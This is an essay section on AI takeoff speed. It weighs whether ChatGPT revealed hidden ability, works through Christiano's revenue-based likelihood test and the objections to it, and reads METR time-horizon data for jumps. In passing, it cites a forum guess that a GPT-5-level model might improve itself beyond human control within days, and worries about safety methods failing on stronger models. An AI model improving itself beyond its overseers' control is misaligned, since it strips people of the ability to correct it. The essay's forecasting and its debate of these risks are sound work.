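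Sydney better supports the narrower claim that a company can have a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT and still end up with a less dependable product. One commenter guessed that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad ones. If so, Christiano would be right that the usual difference in quality was modest, and Habryka would be right that the commercial difference was large.

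### How steady inputs can produce sudden results

In *takes on takeoff*, Gao makes the general point that continuous changes in inputs such as computing power or investment can produce discontinuous jumps in downstream results such as accuracy on a task. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a job right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finishes the job with probability *p*⁵⁰.

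| Errors per step | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

The error rate falls tenfold from each row to the next, but most of the practical value comes between the first row and the second. A customer who tried the model at both of these stages would think something fundamental had changed.

Gao doesn't discuss ChatGPT and doubts that this point divides the two sides, since a gradualist can accept it. Gao worries more about jumps that make safety methods developed on weaker models fail on stronger ones. Such a jump could come from a new technique, or from an old one that works only on large models. It could also come without a new technique, if a network's internal structure changes at some scale or if more of the same kind of thinking crosses a threshold. Gao thinks it is very hard to know which of the many ideas that don't work now will start working with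 a few more orders of magnitude of computing power.

In 2017, Christiano tried RLHF on language models built with an older kind of neural network, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He also told Habryka that he had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about a hundred. If a leading researcher can misjudge his own methods by that much, outsiders have little hope of predicting precisely when another small addition will release existing ability.

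The same history makes the unlock behind ChatGPT look less like a lucky trick. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. His colleagues finished their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a second project then brought the method close to production quality. The chat assistant took most of another year. Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the API, and Schulman said "not exactly." He said an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. The outsider would have needed either reinforcement learning or several rounds of training, with people editing the model's answers each time. Schulman also thought that OpenAI's other recent instruction-following model would have come fairly close with a chat interface.

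Slow work of this kind gives developers repeated chances to notice what a model is becoming able to do. But once a method is known to work, applying it takes little computation. A company that already has a powerful model can use the method without training the model again, so several companies could make the same sudden gain in ability within a short time. The slow part is finding out what works, and people outside the laboratory that finds it may get little warning.

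### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, attributes AI progress to more computing power, more efficient use of it, and fixes for obvious ways in which models are "hobbled" by default. He estimates that each of the first two has contributed a roughly threefold gain per year. The third, which he calls "unhobbling", often takes only a fraction of the computation that went into the original model. His first example is RLHF, which he calls "the magic of ChatGPT".

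His evidence for RLHF is that people rated a small InstructGPT model as highly as an untuned model more than 100 times larger. That comparison measured which answers people preferred, so it doesn't show that RLHF improves performance on every task as much as a hundredfold increase in size would. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF initially lowered some test scores.

Other techniques provide better evidence of hidden ability because they raised success on tasks with checkable results. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through a problem in steps, could improve performance on mathematics and reasoning as much as a more than tenfold increase in computing power. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on a set of longer tasks. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, and on 20% with the further training it had at release. With better training, tools and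 supporting software, the same base model succeeded on nearly 40%, about eight times its original rate.

Aschenbrenner expected that letting models think for longer would unlock the next large gain in ability. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In the board game Hex, extra thinking can substitute for extra training at a fairly steady rate. If the same rate held for language models, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about three of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their errors. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from the same year, similarly thought that manageable changes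 to algorithms and more computing power could change capabilities "quite rapidly once people figure out how to implement them".

These are the clearest statements of the claim that another fairly small training step could release a great deal of existing ability. But Aschenbrenner also writes that the internet contains very little text recording a person's complete reasoning over a month of work, and that models would need "a new kind of training" to learn the extra skills. That sounds more like teaching models new abilities than releasing ones they already have. RLHF could work with little extra training because GPT-3 had already seen a great many questions and answers. The analogy with ChatGPT is weaker for skills that bear less resemblance to anything in the original training data.

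Schulman was more cautious about a similar step, training models to work coherently for long periods. Patel asked whether this would quickly bring them to human level. Schulman thought there might be "phase transitions", after which models could handle much longer tasks, and that some improvement might go quite far. But he didn't expect "this one little thing" to be enough, because models would have other weaknesses, perhaps including poor taste and trouble with ambiguity.

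Aschenbrenner's most distinctive claim is that the economic value of AI could jump even if the models improve steadily. Businesses must do a lot of tedious work to use a half-capable AI, such as changing workflows and building infrastructure. An AI that could join a company like a new remote employee would require much less of this work. If such an AI arrived while businesses were still adapting to its predecessors, they might skip the intermediate stage and adopt it quickly. He calls this a "sonic boom" and says that the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

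This is a problem for Christiano's version of gradualism, which relies on slightly weaker systems already being valuable. Those systems might be valuable in principle but arrive too late for anyone to use them fully. Yet Aschenbrenner's view of how ability grows is close to the gradualists'. He calls GPT-4 "merely the continuation" of a decade of rapid progress and bases his forecasts on straight lines on a graph. He does expect a very fast passage to superintelligence, but through AI systems taking over AI research rather than through the release of dormant ability.

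### How far an unlock can go

Nobody knows how much undiscovered ability a new model has. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 did before it (quoted in Willison, 2023). Neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do when they released it, so they could not know all the ways people might misuse it. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the overhang is large.

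This is the weakest step in the argument from ChatGPT to takeoff. ChatGPT let untrained people do much of what skilled users could already do with careful prompts. Such a change can give millions of people the results a skilled user gets, but it can't produce superhuman results unless the underlying model is already capable of them. Nothing about ChatGPT's reception suggested that GPT-3.5 had that capability.

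An unlock is more worrying when it takes a model beyond its measured ability. In the earlier tax example, a better product could raise ordinary users' score to the experts' 70 without surprising anyone who had seen the experts' results, but a new technique that raised the experts' score to 95 would surprise everybody. ChatGPT was mostly the first kind of change. Chain-of-thought prompting and METR's results are closer to the second, so they are better evidence for the warning about stronger models.

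Developers can look for such jumps before they release a model. Schulman told Patel that he would want many tests running during training, both for misbehavior and for sudden gains in capability. Those tests can detect a jump caused by an addition the developer makes, but they are much less likely to detect one caused by an addition that somebody else discovers once the model is in use.

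## The view that ChatGPT says little about takeoff

Some people who expect a sudden takeoff think ChatGPT is hardly evidence about takeoff at all. They expect the AI that eventually transforms the world to work differently from a language model, so they don't count the success of language models for or against their view. Christiano thinks this excuses them too easily. He argued the point with several people in 2023, in the comments on his short post about how much money AI was making.

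### Christiano's revenue test

Christiano wrote in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a thread of his brief posts on the forum LessWrong, that most people in the dispute agree economic growth will eventually become explosive. They disagree about how much AI will matter before then. On the gradualist view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, and automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of the trend. On the sudden view, they will earn less. Christiano didn't know how much less, so he proposed a range from $10 million a year, which he associated with "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist forecast.

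He then spread the sudden view's forecast evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps got a sixth of the probability. Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up from the bottom. So the third of the forecast that had takeoff coming before AI earned that much had already failed.

Someone who held the sudden view should therefore have put the chance that AI would earn $1 billion a year before takeoff at two-thirds. A gradualist would have been almost certain of it. Dividing the gradualist's probability, roughly 1, by ⅔ gives a likelihood ratio of about 3/2, which means that such revenue before takeoff is about 1.5 times as probable on the gradualist view as on the sudden view. For any annual revenue *R* within the range, the ratio in favor of the gradualist view is 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀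 *R*), where 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion.

| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used up | Ratio favoring the gradualist view |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | 1 |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought the technology of 2023 could earn between $10 billion and $100 billion a year without further progress. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* covered that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a rate of $68 billion a year, which gives a ratio of 2.8. Adding OpenAI, Google and the rest very probably takes the industry past $100 billion a year and the ratio past 3. The exact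 total matters little, since doubling the revenue uses up only another 5% of the range.

A likelihood ratio of 3 would lower a 90% confidence in a sudden takeoff to 75%. It would lower a confidence of one in three, the figure Alexander reports for Christiano, to one in seven. These are real changes of opinion, but someone who began at 90% would still expect a sudden takeoff.

Evidence for a sudden takeoff cannot build up slowly in the same way. Christiano thought this was unavoidable, though it looks unfair. If Alice believes the world will end at a fixed time and Bob believes it could end at any moment up to then, every uneventful day makes Bob's view a little less likely, and he can be proved right only all at once, by the world ending early.

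Another commenter restated the argument in terms of time, saying that Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now, Christiano didn't, and it hasn't. The commenter concluded that everyone should shift towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.5, and also towards people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano accepted this if "now" meant the point at which AI earns $1 billion a year. If it meant 2023, he doubted that his expectations and Yudkowsky's had been very different. He had put the probability of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5% in 2010 and 2% in 2018.

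The test also considers only the level of revenue and ignores how fast it grew, a limitation that nobody in the thread raised. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion, but the ratio would be the same if the rise had taken a decade. Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", in which businesses suddenly adopt AI after years of steady improvement, would count in favor of gradualism as long as explosive growth had not begun. The test is therefore evidence about whether AI matters before takeoff, but not about whether its usefulness increases suddenly.

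The launch of ChatGPT accounts for only a small part of the result. Suppose the excitement it caused raised AI revenue from $100 million a year (an invented figure) to $1 billion. That step covers one-sixth of the range and favors the gradualist view by a factor of 5/4. Most of the evidence comes from what companies have sold since.

### Byrnes and the half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected to treating ChatGPT as evidence about takeoff. He expects a fast takeoff, by which he means less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms can work and the "singularity", the point at which AI far exceeds human ability. But he thinks no early form of AGI exists yet, language models included.

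Byrnes thought Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of software would make, though that software was neither AGI nor a step toward it. In Byrnes's view, Christiano had noticed that belief in a fast takeoff doesn't settle the answer, and had then treated the lack of an answer as a forecast spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion. Byrnes objected that he was not predicting this.

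Byrnes compared the fast takeoff hypothesis to the law of conservation of energy. The law doesn't predict how long half of a sample of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, takes to decay. It would be absurd to read it as predicting anything from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then fault it for being vague. A physicist who wants the half-life uses other knowledge about nuclei. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do, how they might improve and how large the markets are. Surprising revenue would make him question those beliefs but wouldn't change his view of takeoff.

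Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't be so detached from what happens before AGI. If systems that aren't AGI transform the world first, that is a slow takeoff, and AGI becomes a less useful concept for people trying to reduce the risks. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting a limit on the impact of those earlier systems. If they put that limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, they should be able to explain why an impact of $1 trillion is possible and one of $10 trillion is not.

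He could think of one realistic way around this. Someone might expect AGI so soon that weaker systems would have little impact only because they lacked time to spread through the economy. The commenter who had restated the argument in terms of time understood Yudkowsky in much this way. On that reading, revenue climbs at whatever rate it happens to climb until AGI interrupts it, perhaps when AI is already a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably earlier.

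Byrnes thought language models might prove as important as the internet or the printing press and then level off. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but he didn't think it would much change how people should prepare for AGI. As he understood it, slow takeoff matters to safety because early, smaller failures might resemble the later catastrophic ones closely enough to teach people something, and because the world might change so much that today's plans no longer make sense. An internet-sized change would not necessarily bring either. He put the internet's economic impact above $10 trillion, which Christiano thought too high.

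Byrnes also argued that the first part of Christiano's range was uninformative. Translation was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so he thought nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion. Reaching that figure therefore confirmed only the obvious half of Christiano's theory and did not test the controversial half, a future of more than $100 trillion a year. Byrnes admitted that he was guessing what people would have found obvious in the past.

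Byrnes's objection is valid but limited. If the range starts at $1 billion, it contains four tenfold steps, and Anthropic's current revenue favors the gradualist view by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.8. That removes over half of the shift away from a ratio of 1. The objection weakens as revenue grows, however, and one company's annual sales, at its latest quarterly rate, already exceed the figure he gave for the whole translation industry.

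Christiano disagreed that even the early uses had been obvious. He said people could reasonably have doubted, before language models did it, that training a system to imitate human text would make it good enough to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. In 2023 he was still unsure whether the technology could do difficult debugging, draw diagrams for research papers or come up with plausible new designs for machine learning systems. Others might see a clear boundary between what it can and can't do, but he didn't, so he spread his probabilities widely and treated revenue as a rough measure of how far the technology had progressed.

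Byrnes agreed that people who hadn't expected language models to do such impressive things, himself included, had to change their minds when they saw them. But he thought the $1 billion added no further evidence. The IT industry earned over $1 trillion a year, and he suspected that corporate support contracts for the Linux operating system brought in far more than language models did. He was mostly surprised that language models earned so little, "for now".

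### Weak and strong cognition

Byrnes's reply explains why someone might ignore revenue, and another commenter in the thread tried to explain what such a person would consider instead. According to this commenter, people like Yudkowsky distinguish a strong kind of intellectual work, which "scales into generality", from a weak kind, which reaches a ceiling and can have only a limited effect on the world. Their theory is about the properties of the thinking, and nothing in it corresponds directly to dollars. To forecast revenue from it, they would also have to assume how much work the weak kind can do and what customers will pay.

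When a language model earns a great deal of money, someone who holds this theory therefore checks whether its output shows anything that weak cognition shouldn't be able to produce. That would be strong evidence against the theory. If they find nothing like that, they may decide that weak cognition is worth more than they thought and keep the division. The commenter believed Yudkowsky had done this, becoming less certain about the economic value of weak cognition but seeing no evidence about whether the division exists.

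The commenter also questioned how much the evidence mattered. Christiano had told Byrnes that rapidly rising revenue and investment were almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and had perhaps a 25% chance otherwise. That is a ratio of about 4, or two bits, since each bit doubles the odds. His own confidence that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation had gone from 25% to 50%. The commenter accepted these numbers but asked why they justified a public complaint about Yudkowsky. Someone who strongly favored a fast takeoff could update by two bits and still strongly favor it, so others would have trouble telling that they had updated at all.

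The commenter is right about the arithmetic, since someone 99% sure of a fast takeoff who sees evidence four times as likely on the other view should still be 96% sure. The exchange also has a gap, because Christiano's ratio of 4 concerned whether deep learning would transform the world, and a person can believe that it will and still expect the decisive part to be sudden. His revenue argument, with its ratio of 3/2 in 2023, is the one about the shape of takeoff.

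Christiano answered that in messy subjects, a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets between realistic views. He thought it was a mistake to assign 99.9% to anything in such a subject and then wait for ten bits of evidence before updating at all. Each bit is a factor of two, and it takes about ten to bring 99.9% down to 50%, so a couple every few years are too many to ignore. He also noted that Yudkowsky was endlessly condescending towards people who had given only a 50% chance that the response to Covid would be as inept as it was, though their error was also a factor of two.

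His main complaint was that he had seen only vague discussion of the division. The idea that a language model's thinking wouldn't scale into generality seemed "wacky" to him. He wanted people to describe the tasks that such a model couldn't do. If they declined, he would work out what their view predicted and judge it by that. In his experience, language models had surprised those who believed in the division, and their concrete forecasts had turned out badly. He expected that "if you are shameless enough", you could look back at each new achievement, right up to the end, and say it wasn't real thinking.

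Byrnes spent part of a week considering where language models might level off. He distinguished knowing how to do many things from being able to figure out something one doesn't know how to do. He thought language models were very good at recombining concepts that people have already had, but much worse at inventing useful new concepts, noticing contradictions in what they believe, and learning the results permanently so that later work can build on them. In his view, they could do a little of this, but the process would soon go wrong if someone ran it in an endless loop.

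He expected some future system to run the loop without breaking down and so keep figuring out more, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. This would be the discontinuity, and it might come within two years of people learning how to build such a system. Meanwhile, he expected language models mainly to assist smart people, not replace them. He attributed this to architectural limits that he preferred not to describe in public, and added that he could be completely wrong.

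A more recent version of the distinction comes from mathematics. AI systems have settled several famous problems, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, which carried a $1 million prize. In *Thane Ruthenis's shortform*, Ruthenis grants that no human managed this but calls the results unenlightening. Ruthenis describes them as counterexamples and similar constructions that are very laborious to assemble but use known approaches and pieces. Ruthenis sees nothing in them like "move 37", the move in a 2016 match by the Go program AlphaGo that struck experts as truly original. Ruthenis also considers that new concepts may just be ordinary discoveries on a larger scale, in which case more training would produce them.

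At least one specialist sees more originality than this. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A system that does this is also hard to describe as an assistant. Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, because a computer can check the answers, and a single proof doesn't show that a model can go on learning from its own discoveries for months. But if the boundary lies between new constructions and new concepts, it is now much further out than most people would have placed it in 2023, which strengthens Christiano's complaint that the boundary keeps retreating.

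### What Yudkowsky said after the release

Others in the thread spent a lot of time interpreting Yudkowsky, but his own remarks from early 2023 don't perfectly fit either Byrnes's position or the commenter's. He discussed ChatGPT on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast whose hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to start with the chatbot and move on to superintelligence. According to the episode's *Full Transcript*, Adams asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself. Yudkowsky answered "Zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, "or really right either".

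Adams then asked whether ChatGPT was a big leap or an incremental step that happened to catch the public's attention. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had been the big leap and that ChatGPT was a commercialization of it. He said the whole development would seem like one giant leap to someone who had never heard of the earlier models, but it rested on a technology that researchers had published, as he recalled, in 2018. His explanation is very close to Christiano's account of why the public was surprised. They differ over GPT-3, which Yudkowsky considers a leap and a gradualist would see as a continuation of steady progress.

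He also addressed the worry that ChatGPT had a large store of hidden ability. He thought it had some, since users kept finding prompts that made it perform better, and one earlier model had sounded smarter when told that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he argued that each discovery improved the model only slightly, far less than it would need to take over the world. Developers had also trained the model heavily to predict the next line a person would write. Where it failed at this, it probably lacked the necessary ability, because otherwise it would have used it.

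The second reason is weaker than the first. Yudkowsky mentioned that ChatGPT was bad at long multiplication unless it received the right instructions, "in which case suddenly it can do it". A model can evidently fail at a task by default and still be able to do it. His conclusion that ChatGPT was harmless depends mostly on how far it fell short of human ability, which few people in either camp would have disputed. Even so, Yudkowsky, a leading believer in sudden takeoff, did not use ChatGPT as an example of a dangerous overhang.

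Yudkowsky hoped that the technology would level off with that generation or the next, and that a ten-year "AI winter" would follow. He argued that language models were unreliable, useful for tasks where being right 80% of the time was enough but useless for those that required 99.999%, such as driving a car. But he stressed that he was hoping for this slowdown, not predicting it. He thought most of the money going into AI would achieve nothing, but that even 1% of $10 billion could accomplish a lot.

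By the end of March, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, he had conceded in an interview with Lex Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get. Making models larger had improved them more than he expected, although he noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what else it had changed. This didn't change his belief that some threshold lay further on.

On *Bankless* he said he expected AI to reach the threshold when a research laboratory makes a big advance and its AI becomes able to do something critical, most obviously to write the next AI. The advance might come from a giant investment that lets the laboratory buy ten times as many chips, from a new algorithm, or from "some tweaks in last year's algorithmic advance" that finally make it work efficiently. The last possibility resembles the unlock that others saw in ChatGPT, but in a system already close enough to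 the threshold for a small improvement to matter.

Yudkowsky can't easily use Byrnes's defense. Byrnes says his theory doesn't cover language models, but Yudkowsky placed ChatGPT on the same scale of generality as animals and people. He said it had "a little bit of general intelligence", less than a human has, and that it was unclear whether it was more or less general than a chimpanzee. He has long used the step from chimpanzees to humans as his main example of a small change with huge consequences. If ChatGPT was about as general as a chimpanzee, then the next few generations of language models were a fair test of his view. They have improved a great deal and have earned tens of billions of dollars a year, without a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. This doesn't refute him, because he gave no date or number of generations for such a jump.

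### When a theory may decline to predict

Byrnes and Christiano were partly talking about different things. Suppose language models come to earn $20 trillion a year, and then someone invents a new kind of AI that goes from its first demonstration to superintelligence in 18 months. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's measure, because AI had already transformed the world, but fast by Byrnes's. Revenue from language models is direct evidence about whether AI will transform the world before takeoff, but hardly any evidence about how quickly a later invention will improve.

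Byrnes made his position more definite in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, where he argued that a future type of AI, built on different principles from language models, might need very little further research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He guessed between zero and 30 person-years. If so, that type of AI would earn almost nothing before takeoff. This is a forecast about revenue, but it can't be proved wrong until that technology exists. Christiano had acknowledged in his original post that it was unclear whether large deep learning systems were the right category to count.

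A theory need not predict an observation that would be equally likely whether the theory were true or false. Conservation of energy meets that condition for half-lives. Physicists trust the law because it has survived countless tests elsewhere, so its failure to predict the half-life of tritium doesn't weaken it. The theory of a sudden takeoff has no such record. If no event before takeoff can count against the theory, none can support it either, and confidence in it can never rise above what the original arguments about evolution and thresholds justify. Someone who holds the theory in this form also can't cite the shock of ChatGPT's release as a sign of sudden changes to come.

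People can also discount this evidence only in part. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that language models are the wrong category, in which case their revenue is equally likely on both views, and a 50% chance that Christiano's range applies. For that person, Anthropic's revenue favors the gradualist view by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.8. With 80% confidence that the category is wrong, the factor falls to 1.15, and even revenue of $10 trillion a year could raise it only to 1.25. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how sure one is that language models are the wrong category, which revenue alone doesn't settle.

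This is why Christiano's request for a list of tasks matters more than his arithmetic. With a list, people could lose confidence in the category itself as models completed the tasks on it. One participant in the thread did make a specific guess, that a model at about the level of GPT-5 might help discover better designs, improve suddenly and then improve itself beyond human control within days. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and nothing of the kind happened. Other people could still learn something about the view behind the guess, which they could not have done if the participant had refused to make one.

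Byrnes's endless loop is the most clearly specified item anyone in the exchange proposed. It describes something observable, a system that keeps inventing new concepts and building on them without going wrong. If a language model managed this, it would show that Byrnes was wrong about language models, but it would be a poor warning because, by his own account of what such a loop leads to, the takeoff would already have begun.

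## Whether measured ability jumped

People who expect AGI to work differently from a language model can ignore ChatGPT's test scores, but the scores matter to the other two readings. Gradualists claim that ability rose steadily before the launch, which test results can support or undermine. The sudden-change reading depends less on the scores, because an addition that takes little work can raise usable ability while measured ability stays flat. But a jump in measured ability would make its warning about stronger models much more serious.

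### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to compare jumps in very different technologies. The size of a jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed:

*D* = (*y₁* − *y₀*) / *r* − (*t₁* − *t₀*)

The technology stood at *y₀* on date *t₀* and reaches *y₁* on date *t₁*, and *r* is its earlier rate of progress per year. In AI Impacts' example, a trend has been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

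Many technologies improve by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. For those, *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, and in base 2 each unit of *y* is one doubling. *D* is then the number of doublings gained multiplied by the earlier doubling time, minus the time that passed.

Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend overnight has a discontinuity of zero. Similarly, if ChatGPT reached the public late, it could have felt abrupt to everyone who used it while only returning to the trend.

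AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Across 37 technological trends, the project found ten large robust jumps and another five of between ten and a hundred years. Jumps are less common in technology generally than in this sample, because the researchers looked for technologies that people suspected of having them.

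### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 in doublings

Applying the formula to language models requires a measure that covers several years of them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

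Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, and β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. The researchers call *h* the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the latest version of the dataset, increases the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and lowers the estimate for the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. It has no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because those would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR still uses the old figures for those three when it fits the whole trend. They are two seconds for GPT-2 and, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, nine seconds for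 GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Release date | Task length | Doublings since previous model | Months since previous model | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2.2 | 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 2.0 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 | 12 | 4.7 |

Before GPT-3.5, task length had doubled every 6.9 months. GPT-3.5 added two doublings, or about 14 months of progress at that rate, but took 22 months to arrive. *D* is therefore −8 months, which puts GPT-3.5 below the trend. A model on the trend would have managed tasks of 82 seconds.

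GPT-4 then came about 11 months ahead of the earlier trend. Task length had doubled every 8.9 months on average between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. At that rate, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken almost 23 months, but it took 12. Much of that lead made up for the earlier shortfall. Over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, task length doubled every 7.5 months, slightly slower than before GPT-3.

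None of these numbers is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold suits slower technologies. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every 196 days on average over the whole period. At that pace, that length would grow about 400,000-fold in ten years. A model could fall far short of that and still be astonishing, so even a jump of a year or two deserves attention.

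### ChatGPT itself is missing from the data

METR never measured ChatGPT as OpenAI launched it. By the time Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Because OpenAI advertised gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as equivalent in performance, the team used it as a stand-in and gave it the originals' release date. They did the same for GPT-3, using davinci-002. The GPT-3.5 figure therefore describes a model related to the one in ChatGPT, but without the chatbot's conversational training.

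We can still work out how good ChatGPT would have had to be to count as a jump. It came out 30 months after GPT-3, so just to keep up with the trend before GPT-3.5, it would have needed to complete three-minute tasks half the time, which is nearly GPT-4's level. To be a year ahead, it would have needed to complete ten-minute tasks half the time, and those are about three times as long as the tasks GPT-4 could manage. That is very hard to believe, because early ChatGPT users were astonished by how much better GPT-4 was, according to Obsolete. ChatGPT could have been somewhat better than the model used as its stand-in, but it almost certainly wasn't a large upward jump on this scale.

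The estimate for the stand-in also has problems. The shortest tasks, which the researchers wrote to measure models from before 2023, take people 1 to 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. The next set starts at one minute. GPT-3.5's 36 seconds falls in the gap between the two sets, and Kwa and colleagues report that success rates jump at that boundary. They are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the figure for any one model.

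ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect all the models, so comparisons between them would still largely hold. Even if GPT-3.5's estimate alone were too low by that factor, the corrected figure would be 83 seconds, almost exactly on the earlier trend.

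A doubling also doesn't represent the same gain everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes falls in this range, so its lead over GPT-3.5 may look larger than it was. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 falls below this range, where doublings represent more nearly equal gains.

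### Ordinary benchmarks and human preference

Benchmarks from the period allow only a rough check. *Obsolete* quotes scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and HumanEval, which tests programming. The scores are historical, since both tests are much too easy for current models.

| Model | Release | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% | 67% |
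| GPT-5 | August 2025 | a few points higher | 93.4% |

ChatGPT came out between the models in the first two rows. Models clearly improved a great deal over that period, but we can't tell from two scores nearly three years apart whether they improved steadily or leapt in the last weeks. Schulman said that ChatGPT and its immediate predecessors did not differ much on standard benchmarks, which makes a late leap unlikely.

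The scores after GPT-4 also show how a test can make progress look slower than it is. A model that gets 86% right can gain at most 14 more points, so another rise as large as the one from 44% is impossible. Obsolete cites a harder programming test, SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%.

Human preference comes closer to measuring usable ability. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, InstructGPT had an 85% win rate over GPT-3 and a 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. The logistic function in OpenAI's reward model converts these rates into score differences of 1.73 and 0.90. On that scale, the few-shot prompt closed about half the gap between the two models, and training closed the rest.

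That is a considerable improvement, but nobody can say how many years of progress it represents. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to call something a discontinuity, and no earlier series of comparisons exists from which to calculate *r*. The timing is clearer. InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's customers in January 2022, ten months before the launch of ChatGPT, so if people's preferences did jump, most of the jump probably came before the public was paying attention.

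### The faster trend after 2024

Unlike the release of ChatGPT, the arrival of reasoning models coincided with a visible change in measured ability. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering, which resembles the unlock that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

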